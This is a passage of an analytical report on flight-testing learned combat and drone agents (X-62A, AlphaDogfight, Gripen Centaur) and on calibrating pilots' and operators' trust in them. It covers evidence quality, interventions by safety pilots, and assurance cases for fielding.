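The three rows don't measure exactly the same thing. With the moving virtual target, an interception meant coming within three metres. With the real drone, the pilots took over at the last moment to prevent a collision, and the target's flight recording failed 17 seconds after launch. The team used video images to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres for the three successes, though the last two passes were probably closer. Calling them interceptions is a fair judgement based on where the drone was heading, but nobody measured them against the three-metre limit.

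Van Hamersveld and colleagues call the flight performance comparable to simulation. In the corrected simulator, the policy intercepted about 83% of targets it approached from behind, 58% head-on and 47% at 45 degrees. The flight result of three interceptions in six attempts is within that range, but it is also consistent with many other success rates. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would still make three or fewer interceptions in about one in ten sets of six attempts.

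The table's totals also omit the difficult early flights, and the team reports on only one of the more than 120 policies it trained, the one that succeeded in flight. Still, the paper describes every engagement in its three test series, including the failures, and explains the team's mistakes. The public accounts of fighter tests provide much less information.

The target in the flights was a model aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan, flying at a height of about 90 metres and a speed of about 54 kilometres an hour. The weapons that motivate the paper fly one to two kilometres up at more than 250 kilometres an hour, so the flights don't yet show that the drone could stop them. The flights also don't show that a learned policy was the best choice, because the team flew only the policy. In simulation, against targets moving at 72 kilometres an hour, a simple conventional method that always steers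 towards the target succeeded 92% of the time and the policy only 70%, although the policy did better under most other conditions.

### The 5–0 dogfight

The best-known result in learned air combat was achieved entirely in simulation. On 20 August 2020, an agent built by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, as their host, Johns Hopkins APL, announced. The trials were a preliminary to ACE. DeMay and colleagues list three questions the trials were meant to answer, none of them about safety or reliability: whether an agent could learn to dogfight, whether companies outside the usual defence contractors would take part, and whether a competition could speed up development. The answer to the first was clearly yes.

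The simulation made the fight simpler than a real one. It pitted two aircraft against each other at close range. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, along with an enlarged outline of its aircraft. The organisers designed this display to match the information the agent received, which was fair to the pilot. But in a real fight, both sides would have to get this information from their eyes and sensors, and it can be late or wrong.

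The winning tactic also depended on the setting. GTRI, a research institute at Georgia Tech that entered its own agent, explains that Heron's agent won by facing its opponents and shooting at them, a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use. In a simulator, an agent that makes a mistake during such a pass loses only a point. GTRI adds that pilots don't normally train in virtual reality and that the outcome might have been different in a setting they knew. The agent had never flown in the pilots' usual setting, so it might also have performed differently there.

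DeMay and colleagues conclude that agents could surpass human experts. The match supports this for one pilot under these rules. Their full report to DARPA is marked for official use only, so the public account contains the scores but no complete record of how often the agents broke rules or crashed.

### The X-62A against simulated and crewed opponents

The first flights on the X-62A used simulated opponents. Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from two programmes shared 12 flights, according to The Aviationist, an aviation news site. Agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought at long range, and ACE's agents flew close-range dogfights. These flights could reveal errors in the simulated aerodynamics and delays without the risk of hitting another aircraft, but the opponents still behaved only as the developers had programmed them.

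In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 for the first time. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, and a safety pilot who waited for the agent to make an obvious mistake would have reacted too late. The order of the tests therefore mattered, because it let the team observe the agent in slower-developing situations before relying on it in nose-to-nose attacks.

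The safety pilots didn't have to use their switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that an agent can manoeuvre near a crewed aircraft in a carefully prepared exercise. But the statement covers only the dogfights, not all 21 of the programme's test flights. Kohler doesn't say who won the dogfights, how many flights included a crewed opponent, how often pilots took over on the others, or how often the X-62A's automatic safety trips disconnected an agent.

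It is also hard to tell how much of the success was due to learning. Several companies and Johns Hopkins APL supplied agents, and Shield AI says it combined reinforcement learning with other techniques in its own. Each agent also depended on ADOM, a layer of ordinary software that APL had written to connect it to the aircraft, simulate its weapons, and apply training rules and safety procedures. An APL engineer said, "Without ADOM, the AI agents can't fly the X-62A." No public account shows which decisions came from the learned networks and which ones ADOM made or prevented.

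Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft on 2 May 2024 while an agent flew it. His flight showed how confident the programme's leaders were, but it added only one flight to the evidence.

People involved in the tests made more cautious claims than some of the headlines did. The Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Kohler that dogfighting was a problem the team had to solve so that it could start testing learned agents in the air, and that seeing the programme only as proof that the aircraft could dogfight would miss the point. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, lists what the X-62A had not yet dealt with: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. It adds that teams had worked with a fixed task, fixed inputs and a fixed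 set of actions, and warns that such constraints could cause more trouble as the tests became more realistic.

### Who was flying the Gripen

In a 2025 Swedish project, the aircraft maker Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's agent Centaur in a Gripen E, an operational type of fighter. Saab (2025) reports three flights, beginning on 28 May. The agent trained through self-play, fighting copies of itself. Its task was combat beyond visual range, where sensors and timing matter more than tight turns.

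The published accounts differ on whether Centaur or the pilot flew the aircraft. Helsing (2025) says that the Gripen gave control to Centaur, which carried out complex manoeuvres against another Gripen and told the pilot when to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that on the third, against a crewed Gripen D, a pilot followed the agent's commands. "Via a simulator" may mean that a real Gripen flew against simulated targets, which would agree with Saab's count of three flights. The description of the third flight is harder to reconcile with Helsing's account. A pilot who carries out an agent's commands can refuse a bad one before it has any effect, so such a flight tests the agent's advice more than its control of the aircraft.

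According to Saab, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the data that the aircraft normally receives from command and control. Removing a source of data is a good way to look for hidden dependence on it. But the companies haven't published how Centaur performed under each condition, how many engagements there were, or whether the pilot ever overruled it. Saab planned further flights that year and more training based on the flight data.

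### Missile evasion and live sensor data

Two later projects on the X-62A addressed some of the gaps between the earlier tests and real combat. In HAVE REMY, students at the Test Pilot School helped Lockheed Martin train an agent to evade missiles. They defined the scenario, gave feedback on the agent in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator, and flew it on the X-62A. Lockheed Martin claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points, The Aviationist reports. A test point is a single planned manoeuvre or measurement, and one flight can include many. The company doesn't say how many flights there were or how many test points went as predicted.

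The engineers could send a corrected agent to the aircraft within hours, so the 100 test points may be spread over several versions. The Aviationist couldn't tell from the announcement whether the team had repeated the cycle of training and flying or gone through it once. The students also assessed monitoring programs that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its performance in simulation. These may be the most promising part for verification, since published results from them would show directly how much the two differ.

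In April 2026, HAVE HEAT replaced simulated target data with data from a live sensor. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, which is too few to establish a low failure rate. Kohler adds that the team of military, government and company engineers finished all the ground testing within three months.

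The agent acted on real sensor data while it flew, which answered the first of the test pilot's reservations from 2025 but left the others open. Neither account says that the T-38 tried to escape, that anyone interfered with the sensor, or that the agent had to choose between several aircraft. They also don't mention any aborted runs or interventions by the pilot. A Lockheed Martin vice president said that the agent could close the loop from sensor to action "effectively and reliably". The flights support "effectively" under these conditions, but the company hasn't published the figures that would support "reliably". An Air Force officer at the school made a claim that is easier to defend, saying only that the project bridged a capability gap and would help the school to test advanced autonomy faster.

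D'Urso (2026) notes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the Air Force revealed the April flights only on 4 August. Delays like this are normal for military work, and part of the sensor data was classified. But outsiders who hear of tests only after they succeed can't know how many failed tests went unreported.

### From one test aircraft to several

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how many flights a programme can make and rules out tests with several such aircraft at once. The converted F-16s of the VENOM programme should ease both limits. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent was flying one of them in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot in the cockpit can switch between human and agent control, and the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. If the conversion works as DARPA describes, engineers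 can change the agent without requalifying that software.

The announcement doesn't report the number of flights, the manoeuvres that the agent flew, how often the pilot took over, or which parts of the agent were learned. DARPA presents the flights mainly as progress on the equipment for testing agents, and they are better evidence of that than of the agent's abilities.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will use the F-16s next, and plans to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range. This raises the problem of other pilots again, because each agent will have to cope with the others' mistakes. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was then running the programme, said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat agents will perform and whether people can trust them in the confusion of war.

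### A wrong turn on an easy task

The most useful public account of an intervention is one that a test pilot describes in War on the Rocks. In autumn 2025, an agent flying one of the Air Force's new uncrewed aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot had to override it. The task involved no combat, and the agent only had to hold an altitude and a speed inside a defined area.

The agent had to work out for itself which way to turn to stay in the area. The pilot points out that this would be easy for a human, who has common sense and training, and for a conventional autopilot that follows fixed rules. This complicates test planning, because teams tend to start with tasks that are easy for people. Pope and colleagues explain that ACE started with the dogfight partly because pilots have to master it before they move on to more complicated missions. The order of difficulty may be different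 for an agent, so a team can't assume that an agent that has passed a hard test will also pass the easy ones.

The team had a safe heading ready, an expert on call and a pilot watching, and these preparations worked. The pilot warns that combat missions won't have these conditions. The article doesn't name the aircraft type or say what caused the turn, whether a learned part of the software was responsible, or how many similar interventions there were. It is one person's account of one flight, so it can't show how often such events happen. But anyone counting only safe landings would have recorded this flight as a success despite the intervention.

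The wingman's testers should therefore record every intervention and the agent's last inputs and commands before it. They can then start the simulator from the same moment and let the simulated wingman fly on without intervention. If it leaves its area or comes too close to another aircraft, the intervention probably prevented a breach, and the developers have a fault to fix. If the simulated wingman never makes the turn, the simulator is missing whatever caused it, and the team has to find the cause before relying on the simulator again.

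## Matching operators' trust to the evidence

Testers can replay an intervention in the simulator and take days to judge it, but an operator has to decide during the flight whether to let the wingman carry on, often within seconds and while doing another job. The results of tests, searches and proofs help at that moment only if the operator can tell from them when the agent is likely to be right.

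### What calibrated trust requires

Lee and See describe two ways in which trust can be badly calibrated: overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, and distrust falls short of it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

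An operator's trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A pilot's trust has poor resolution if it is almost as high when the wingman is 60% reliable as when it is 95% reliable. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A pilot whose trust is specific might rely on the wingman to hold formation but not to evade a missile, and might watch it more closely when haze comes in.

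A figure such as "one failure in 10,000 sorties" doesn't show which functions fail or under what conditions. It can help a commander decide how many aircraft to send, but a pilot can't use it to decide whether to watch the wingman during the next turn. Operators need separate results for each function and condition, and a list of untested conditions.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in automation: how well it performs, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Suppose the wingman drifts out of position in a strong wind. A pilot who knows only that it has flown well until now may stop trusting it altogether. A pilot who also knows that it trained only in light winds can take over in strong winds and keep relying on it in light ones.

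Making operators suspicious of everything would not solve the problem. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this explanation needs more research.

### The value of relying selectively

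An invented example shows how much selective reliance can help. An agent decides correctly in 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The operator decides correctly in 85% of both, and 80% of all cases are familiar.

| Who decides | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the agent | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Always the operator | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| The agent in familiar cases, the operator in unfamiliar ones | 95% | 85% | 93% |

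The last total is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.93. Neither the agent nor the operator has improved, so the whole gain comes from knowing which cases are familiar. An operator who knows only that the agent is right 88% of the time has good reason to always rely on it, and so misses the extra five percentage points.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides about pilots and dogfighting agents, uses a definition that captures this mistake. It compares the probability that the agent will succeed, p(agent), the probability that the person would succeed, p(person), and the person's own estimate of the agent's chances, p(trust):

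- Overtrust: p(trust) > p(person) > p(agent)
- Undertrust: p(trust) < p(person) < p(agent)

An operator who applies the 88% figure to an unfamiliar case overtrusts the agent. The operator relies on the agent because 88% is higher than their own 85%, but the agent's true chance of being right in that case is 60%. If a few bad experiences lower the operator's estimate to 80%, the operator undertrusts the agent in familiar cases, where it is right 95% of the time. An error in the estimate counts as overtrust or undertrust under this definition only if it leads to the wrong choice. Estimating 88% when the true figure is 95% does no harm here, because the operator still relies on the agent.

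The overall figure can also go out of date. If war reduces the share of familiar cases from 80% to 40%, an operator who always relies on the agent gets 74% right, which is worse than never relying on it. One who relies on it selectively still gets 89% right.

But the operator must be able to tell the cases apart. If the operator classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time, the original 93% falls to 91.7%. If the operator classifies fewer than about 62% of cases correctly, always relying on the agent gives better results. The wingman's developers should therefore describe the conditions in which it performs poorly in terms a pilot can recognise from the cockpit, such as haze or more than four nearby aircraft, rather than as "inputs unlike those in training", which may be more accurate but doesn't let a pilot tell when it applies.

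### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between these two incidents, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, without hurting anyone. Patriot's software follows hand-written rules, but its crews faced the same kind of decision as the wingman's operator.

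The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado published its findings in 2004. The Patriot computer had used the aircraft's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery had received no reply to its electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have changed the classification. The board found that the criteria for this classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system but had too little training in recognising false alarms.

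A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's identification equipment had performed badly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

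With so many friendly sorties, even a low error rate can make a large share of "missile" labels wrong. If the system correctly labelled all nine missiles but mislabelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false labels along with the nine correct ones, so roughly three in ten would be wrong. A crew that knew only the error rate per sortie would trust the label far too much. The crew needs to know how often a "missile" label is correct, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

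Overtrust was only one cause of the shootdowns. Better identification equipment or communications might have prevented them whatever the crews believed. The Tornado case also shows the limits of requiring a human decision. A person did decide to fire, but had little time and no good reason to doubt the computer.

### Pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

Automatic ground collision avoidance, which pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground, had the opposite problem. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an air safety society, reports that pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system despite its potential to save lives. According to the slides, extensive interviews and surveys, repeated redesign, and making the system's workings visible helped build trust.

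For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each about the system and what had changed their minds about it. The pilots' most important reason for trusting it was that it avoided needless pull-ups. They also valued its reliability in tests, its use of a manoeuvre that resembled the one they had learned in training, and two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as the aircraft approaches the point at which the system will act.

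The arrows could also encourage overtrust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground, or treat the system as a combat tool because they believe it will always save them. The designers had assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had without it. The interviews are therefore good evidence of why test pilots came to trust the system, but they don't measure whether the pilots trusted it the right amount. Test pilots also had direct experience of the system's development, which most squadron pilots lack.

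Studies of squadron pilots followed. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a four-year plan to track how their trust developed in service. The first year's results, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017), showed that pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well. The researchers asked about stories and reputation as well as direct experience. This makes sense because the system rarely acts, so many pilots will form their opinion from a colleague's account of a save or a needless pull-up.

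*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) used survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots. Pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it, whereas ease of use had only a medium-sized relationship with perceived usefulness. Usage is a sensible measure for a safeguard that pilots can switch off, but it can't show whether pilots who leave the system on also fly more recklessly. The system also returns control after each recovery, so pilots never have to exercise the continuous judgement that a learned wingman would require.

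### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's ACE programme planned to measure trust from the start. DARPA's *ACE* lists four aims: measuring, calibrating, increasing and predicting people's trust in combat autonomy. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it, because calibrating trust in an unreliable agent means reducing it.

In the basic experiment, an agent flew the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle and could take over at any time. Test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses (DARPA, 2023). The idea was that a pilot who trusted the agent would concentrate on the battle, while one who didn't would keep checking the agent's flying.

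Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested this with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. They tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their mental workload and performance on the battle task. They derived possible signs of trust from how often pilots disconnected the agent, how they divided their gaze between the agent's flying and their other work, and their workload. They validated these measures against conventional questionnaires.

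The study shows that researchers can measure signs of trust continuously in real flight without interrupting the pilot. It does not establish whether that trust was justified. Highland and colleagues say that future work must sort the measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which requires knowing how well the agent was flying at each moment. If a pilot disconnects the agent just before it would have hit another aircraft, the measurement indicates low trust, but the pilot's judgement was good. A pilot who never checks the agent may trust it too much or be too busy to look.

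SoarTech, a company that worked on the first phase of ACE, built a virtual-reality cockpit to test ways of correcting miscalibrated trust. Taylor describes three cues on the pilot's head-mounted display:

- Whether the agent considered its position offensive, neutral or defensive, with an arrow for the trend.
- The estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.
- The direction and force of the agent's next manoeuvre.

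Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when the agent was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and that cue would be useful only if it were reliable. The manoeuvre cue wasn't fully working during the evaluation. The team also had to slow the display, because the agent reassessed its situation several times a second, faster than a pilot could follow. These findings were early, and there are no published figures for how much each cue changed the pilots' decisions. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) describes comparing pilots' trust with the agent's actual capability as the next step.

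Smith and Schnell (2026) later reported clearer benefits in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which tested a system that guides how pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and their other tasks. With the system on, task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. This is useful evidence about attention, and lower workload could give a pilot more time to notice a problem. But "calibrating" in the title refers to awareness, and higher trust is an improvement only if trust had been too low. The agents' control was also only simulated during the live manoeuvres, so the result doesn't show how well trust would match a real agent's strengths and weaknesses.

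In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held an ACE event in simulators to assess how well pilots and agents worked together, with trust flights in the X-62A to follow. The public accounts don't include the results of either. Officials told journalists that the results of the X-62A dogfights were impressive, but withheld the agents' win/loss ratio for national security reasons (Breaking Defense, 2024). Outsiders therefore can't judge whether pilots' trust matched the agents' performance. The programme may have compared the two privately, and secrecy about combat performance is understandable, but the published studies support claims about measuring trust, but not about matching it to performance.

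A fighter pilot may soon supervise several drones at once, and one unreliable drone could affect trust in the rest. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports an experiment in which 13 current and retired fighter pilots each monitored four simulated drones in six scenarios. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios. The researchers found no evidence that its errors lowered trust in the others, although they could easily have missed a modest effect with so few participants.

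If the drones run different software, pilots are right to judge how far to trust each one separately. But if four drones run the same policy, an error by one is evidence about all four, because the others would probably make the same mistake in the same situation. An error caused by a damaged sensor concerns only the aircraft with that sensor. Pilots who don't know whether the fault is in the policy or the aircraft can't tell how many of the drones to distrust.

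### Tools for seeing what an agent is doing

Explanation tools are meant to help people predict when an agent will be wrong. One common kind highlights the inputs that influenced a decision. Suppose the wingman commands a 20-degree turn. A program can remove or slightly change one input at a time and record the new command. If removing the data on one nearby aircraft shrinks the turn to three degrees, but changing the wind data hardly affects it, the program highlights that aircraft on the pilot's display.

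Removing an input and checking whether the policy's command changes can reveal a decision made for the wrong reason, such as a turn influenced by an aircraft too far away to matter. This test doesn't show that the turn is correct, because a policy can consider the right aircraft and still turn the wrong way. Removing an input can also create a situation the policy never met in training, so its new command may reveal little about how it made the original decision.

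Procter, De Ath and colleagues tried similar highlighting with air traffic controllers (*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026). The controllers thought aloud as they watched two agents manage simulated traffic. For each aircraft an agent controlled, the display marked the other aircraft that constrained its route. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and chooses one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the routes of related aircraft together and displays its full plan. Neither is a learned agent, so the results apply to the wingman only by analogy.

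The highlighting helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers said that the 12-knot difference was "basically nothing". In another case, they couldn't understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They found Falcon's plans informative but harder to interpret. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller described feeling increasingly negative towards it.

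Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers used what they saw to calibrate their trust, and that an agent could be safe and transparent but still fall short of professional standards. Their examples suggest that a good explanation can rightly lower trust. But the findings are preliminary and qualitative, and they include neither the number of controllers nor a measure of how often their judgements were right. A controller may also distrust an agent for solving a problem in an unfamiliar but better way.

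A second kind of tool summarises how a policy behaves across many flights, so that operators can learn its habits before they fly with it. It has to choose a few minutes from thousands of hours. One method uses the policy's estimates of future reward to find the moments that matter most:

importance of a situation = value of the best action − value of the worst action

In empty sky, the best action might be worth 100 and the worst 98, so the choice hardly matters. Close to the fighter, the values might be 100 and −50, so the program would include that moment in the summary. The method depends on the agent's own estimates, so it may leave out a dangerous situation if those estimates don't reflect the danger. A summary of only successful escapes could also convince pilots that the wingman always escapes. The developers should add failures from their searches and state how often each kind occurs.

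In 2023, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, described ARLIN (Assured Reinforcement Learning Model Interrogation), an open-source toolkit that helps engineers find a policy's weak points. It records a trained agent in operation, groups situations that the network represents in similar ways, and maps how the agent moves between groups. Engineers can then look for groups that often lead to failure, or in which the agent's choice of action is uncertain. For the wingman, such a group might contain turns near a corner of the assigned area with another aircraft behind. The map can include only situations that occurred in the recorded runs, so an enemy's new tactic would be missing. Pilots would also need a plain description of each group, because they couldn't tell from a label such as "group 14" which situations it covers.

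### Warnings based on confidence

An agent could also warn the operator when it is unsure. Taylor summarises two experiments with this kind of cue. In one, from 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a neural network that advised them about in-flight icing. Fifteen instructor pilots knew only its overall reliability, while another 15 also saw its current confidence and recent trend. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. This is much stronger evidence of calibration than a rise in reported trust, because pilots changed what they did when the situation called for it.

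In 2020, Okamura and Yamada tested four cues that appeared only when a person seemed to rely on an agent too much or too little. All four improved calibration compared with no cue. Showing a cue only when necessary also fits the comments from SoarTech's pilots, and it saves space on a crowded display. But the system first has to detect miscalibration, which requires a good estimate of the agent's reliability in the current situation.

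The invented reliance example shows how good a warning must be. Suppose the operator relies on the agent unless a warning appears. If the warning appears in a share c of unfamiliar cases and a share f of familiar ones, the overall success rate is

0.88 + 0.05c − 0.08f

A warning that appears in 80% of unfamiliar cases and 10% of familiar ones raises the success rate from 88% to 91.2%. If it appears in half of the familiar cases, the benefit disappears, because the operator too often takes over when the agent would have done better. An operator who gets so many false warnings may also start to ignore them.

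An agent can be confident even when it is about to fail. The Go program KataGo often gave itself a very high chance of winning until just before it lost, so a warning based on that estimate would have come too late. SoarTech's design therefore used a separate assessor, which estimated the agent's chances from its past performance in similar situations. This helps with known weaknesses, but past performance may be a poor guide to the agent's chances against a tactic that an enemy has invented to defeat it.

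### More trust or better trust

A hypothetical experiment on a new cockpit display shows why researchers have to measure reliance separately for cases where the agent is strong and cases where it is weak. The experiment uses the same agent and operators as the earlier example.

| | Reliance in familiar cases | Reliance in unfamiliar cases | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the display | 80% | 60% | 88.4% |
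| Display that makes the agent seem more capable | 95% | 95% | 87.9% |
| Display that identifies unfamiliar cases | 95% | 20% | 91.6% |

Both displays would look successful in an experiment with only familiar cases. The first would probably also score better on a trust questionnaire, although it slightly worsens operators' decisions.

Most of the studies with pilots examine the causes, signs or amount of trust rather than its calibration. The two experiments that Taylor summarises provide better evidence of improved calibration, but neither involved combat or a policy learned by trial and error.

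| Study | Participants | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons and colleagues | 15 test pilots | Reasons for trusting a collision avoidance system |
| *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* | 142 F-16 pilots | A link between perceived usefulness and use |
| Highland and colleagues | 9 pilots | Signs of trust that researchers can measure in flight |
| Smith and Schnell | Pilots in live combat manoeuvres | More trust, better task performance and less workload |
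| McGuirl and Sarter | 30 instructor pilots | Better-calibrated use of an icing aid |
| Okamura and Yamada | People working with a simulated agent | Better-calibrated trust with any of four cues |
| Procter and colleagues | Air traffic controllers | Fault-finding that lowered trust, without a measure of accuracy |

### Stopping a surprising agent or judging it

Even a well-informed operator will sometimes see the wingman do something unexpected. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026), the test pilot who overrode the wrong turn on an uncrewed aircraft, proposes guidance for these moments. His own instinct is to stop when a machine surprises him. Aircrews usually treat a surprise as a malfunction, and with conventional software they are usually right. An agent, however, may have found a good solution that the operator didn't anticipate.

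Search proposes an "agent manual" that would teach operators to expect surprises and judge each one on its merits. It would cover supervising agents on any type of aircraft, as existing Air Force manuals do for flight testing and medical evacuation across the fleet. It would rate each task by its difficulty for the agent and use simulators to produce a "heatmap" of the agent's reliability. It would also account for the operator's attention. Search says that he could land only one drone with a joystick but might manage hundreds on fixed patrols, while a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send only one command every five minutes.

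Search considers three alternatives and rejects them all. Senior leaders could order units to use agents in a certain way, but he thinks the people who fight should decide what is useful. Aircraft manuals could tell crews to expect the unexpected, but that advice is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend its directive on autonomous weapons, but the necessary detail doesn't belong in such a document. Air Combat Command has already drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft. Search has reviewed them and says operators still have no guidance on how to tell whether an agent's unexpected behaviour is clever or a malfunction.

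Stopping the agent whenever it does something surprising makes most sense when a mistake could kill someone and a clever move would gain little. If 30 of every 100 surprising actions are faults, and an operator who judges each one is right 80% of the time, then judging keeps 56 good actions that stopping every time would lose, but lets through six faults. Judging is the better policy only if the harm from a fault is less than about nine times the benefit of a good action. On a test flight, a fault might mean a mid-air collision, while the team can always repeat the exercise, so stopping makes sense. In combat, a surprising move might save the fighter pilot's life, and interrupting it might also be dangerous.

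The two approaches therefore suit different situations, and Search himself chose to step in on his test flight. But an operator who has two seconds to judge a manoeuvre, or who can send only one command every five minutes, may be right much less than 80% of the time. Some cases need a simple rule set in advance. For example, the wingman's pilot could stop any unexpected turn towards the fighter, and allow an unexpected patrol route if it stayed inside the assigned area and away from other aircraft.

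Search recognises that a heatmap from simulation could mislead operators if live sensors provide worse data than the simulated ones, or if the latest software update contains a bug. The heatmap is his own proposal, not Air Force policy, but others have reached a similar view of the work that remains. *Will airmen trust AI?*, a Defense One article (Tucker, 2026), reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions.

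Retraining makes the manual harder to maintain. An operator who has flown with one version for months will carry expectations over to the next, even if the new one handles haze or a crowded formation differently. Each entry in the heatmap should therefore list the version, the test conditions and the number of tests. If nobody has tested the current version in those conditions, the entry should be blank so that the operator doesn't mistake an old result for a new one.

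## Deciding whether an agent may be fielded

The official who decides whether to field a version of an agent needs to see everything known about it, as well as what remains unknown. An assurance case presents this information as a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. It gives evidence for each step and states what must be true for each piece of evidence to support the claim. A reviewer who accepts every test result can still reject the argument if they doubt one of these assumptions.

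### The wingman's case for keeping its distance

Suppose the developers claim that version 7 of the policy, flying with its safeguard in its stated operating conditions, comes within 150 metres of another aircraft on at most one sortie in 10,000. The results in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 30,000 simulated sorties without a breach | Simulated sorties are a fair sample of real ones |
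| Search | No opponent trained with up to 5,000 chip-days of computing forced a breach | The enemy has no better method and no more computing |
| Proof | The policy never commands a turn towards an aircraft less than 300 metres away | The reported position of that aircraft is right to within 20 metres |
| Run-time assurance | A barrier filter keeps the modelled wingman at least 150 metres away, whatever the policy commands | Position data are less than 0.3 seconds old, the autopilot obeys, and other aircraft turn no harder than the model allows |
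| Flight | 60 sorties near live aircraft without a breach, at distances within ten metres of those predicted | Prepared test flights resemble service |

Only the first row supports a figure as low as one in 10,000, and that row depends on the simulator. The flights provide a check on the simulator, but by themselves they could not rule out a failure rate of almost 5%.

The weakest point is the assumption, shared by four of the five rows, that the sensors detect every aircraft in range. The simulated sensors always do, and the search, the proof and the filter all work from the positions that the sensors report. If the real sensors miss an aircraft, neither the policy nor the filter will do anything to avoid it. Suppose they miss a nearby aircraft on one sortie in 2,000, and the wingman then comes within 150 metres of it one time in four. That would cause a breach on one sortie in 8,000, which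 exceeds the limit even if the policy makes no mistakes. The 60 test flights had only about a 3% chance of including such a miss.

The developers can repair the argument by dividing the limit in two, with one breach in 20,000 sorties for missed aircraft and the same for everything else. To be 95% confident in both halves together, they need 97.5% confidence in each. For everything else, that takes about 73,800 clean simulated sorties, which require only computing time. For the sensors, they must show that a miss happens on fewer than one sortie in 5,000, which takes about 18,400 real sorties without a miss. Crewed fighters carrying the same sensors in similar conditions could fly these instead of the wingman, and 200 of them flying ten sorties a month each would finish in a little over nine months. The result would still hold after the policy is retrained, because retraining doesn't change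 the sensors. The figure of one in four would still come from the simulator.

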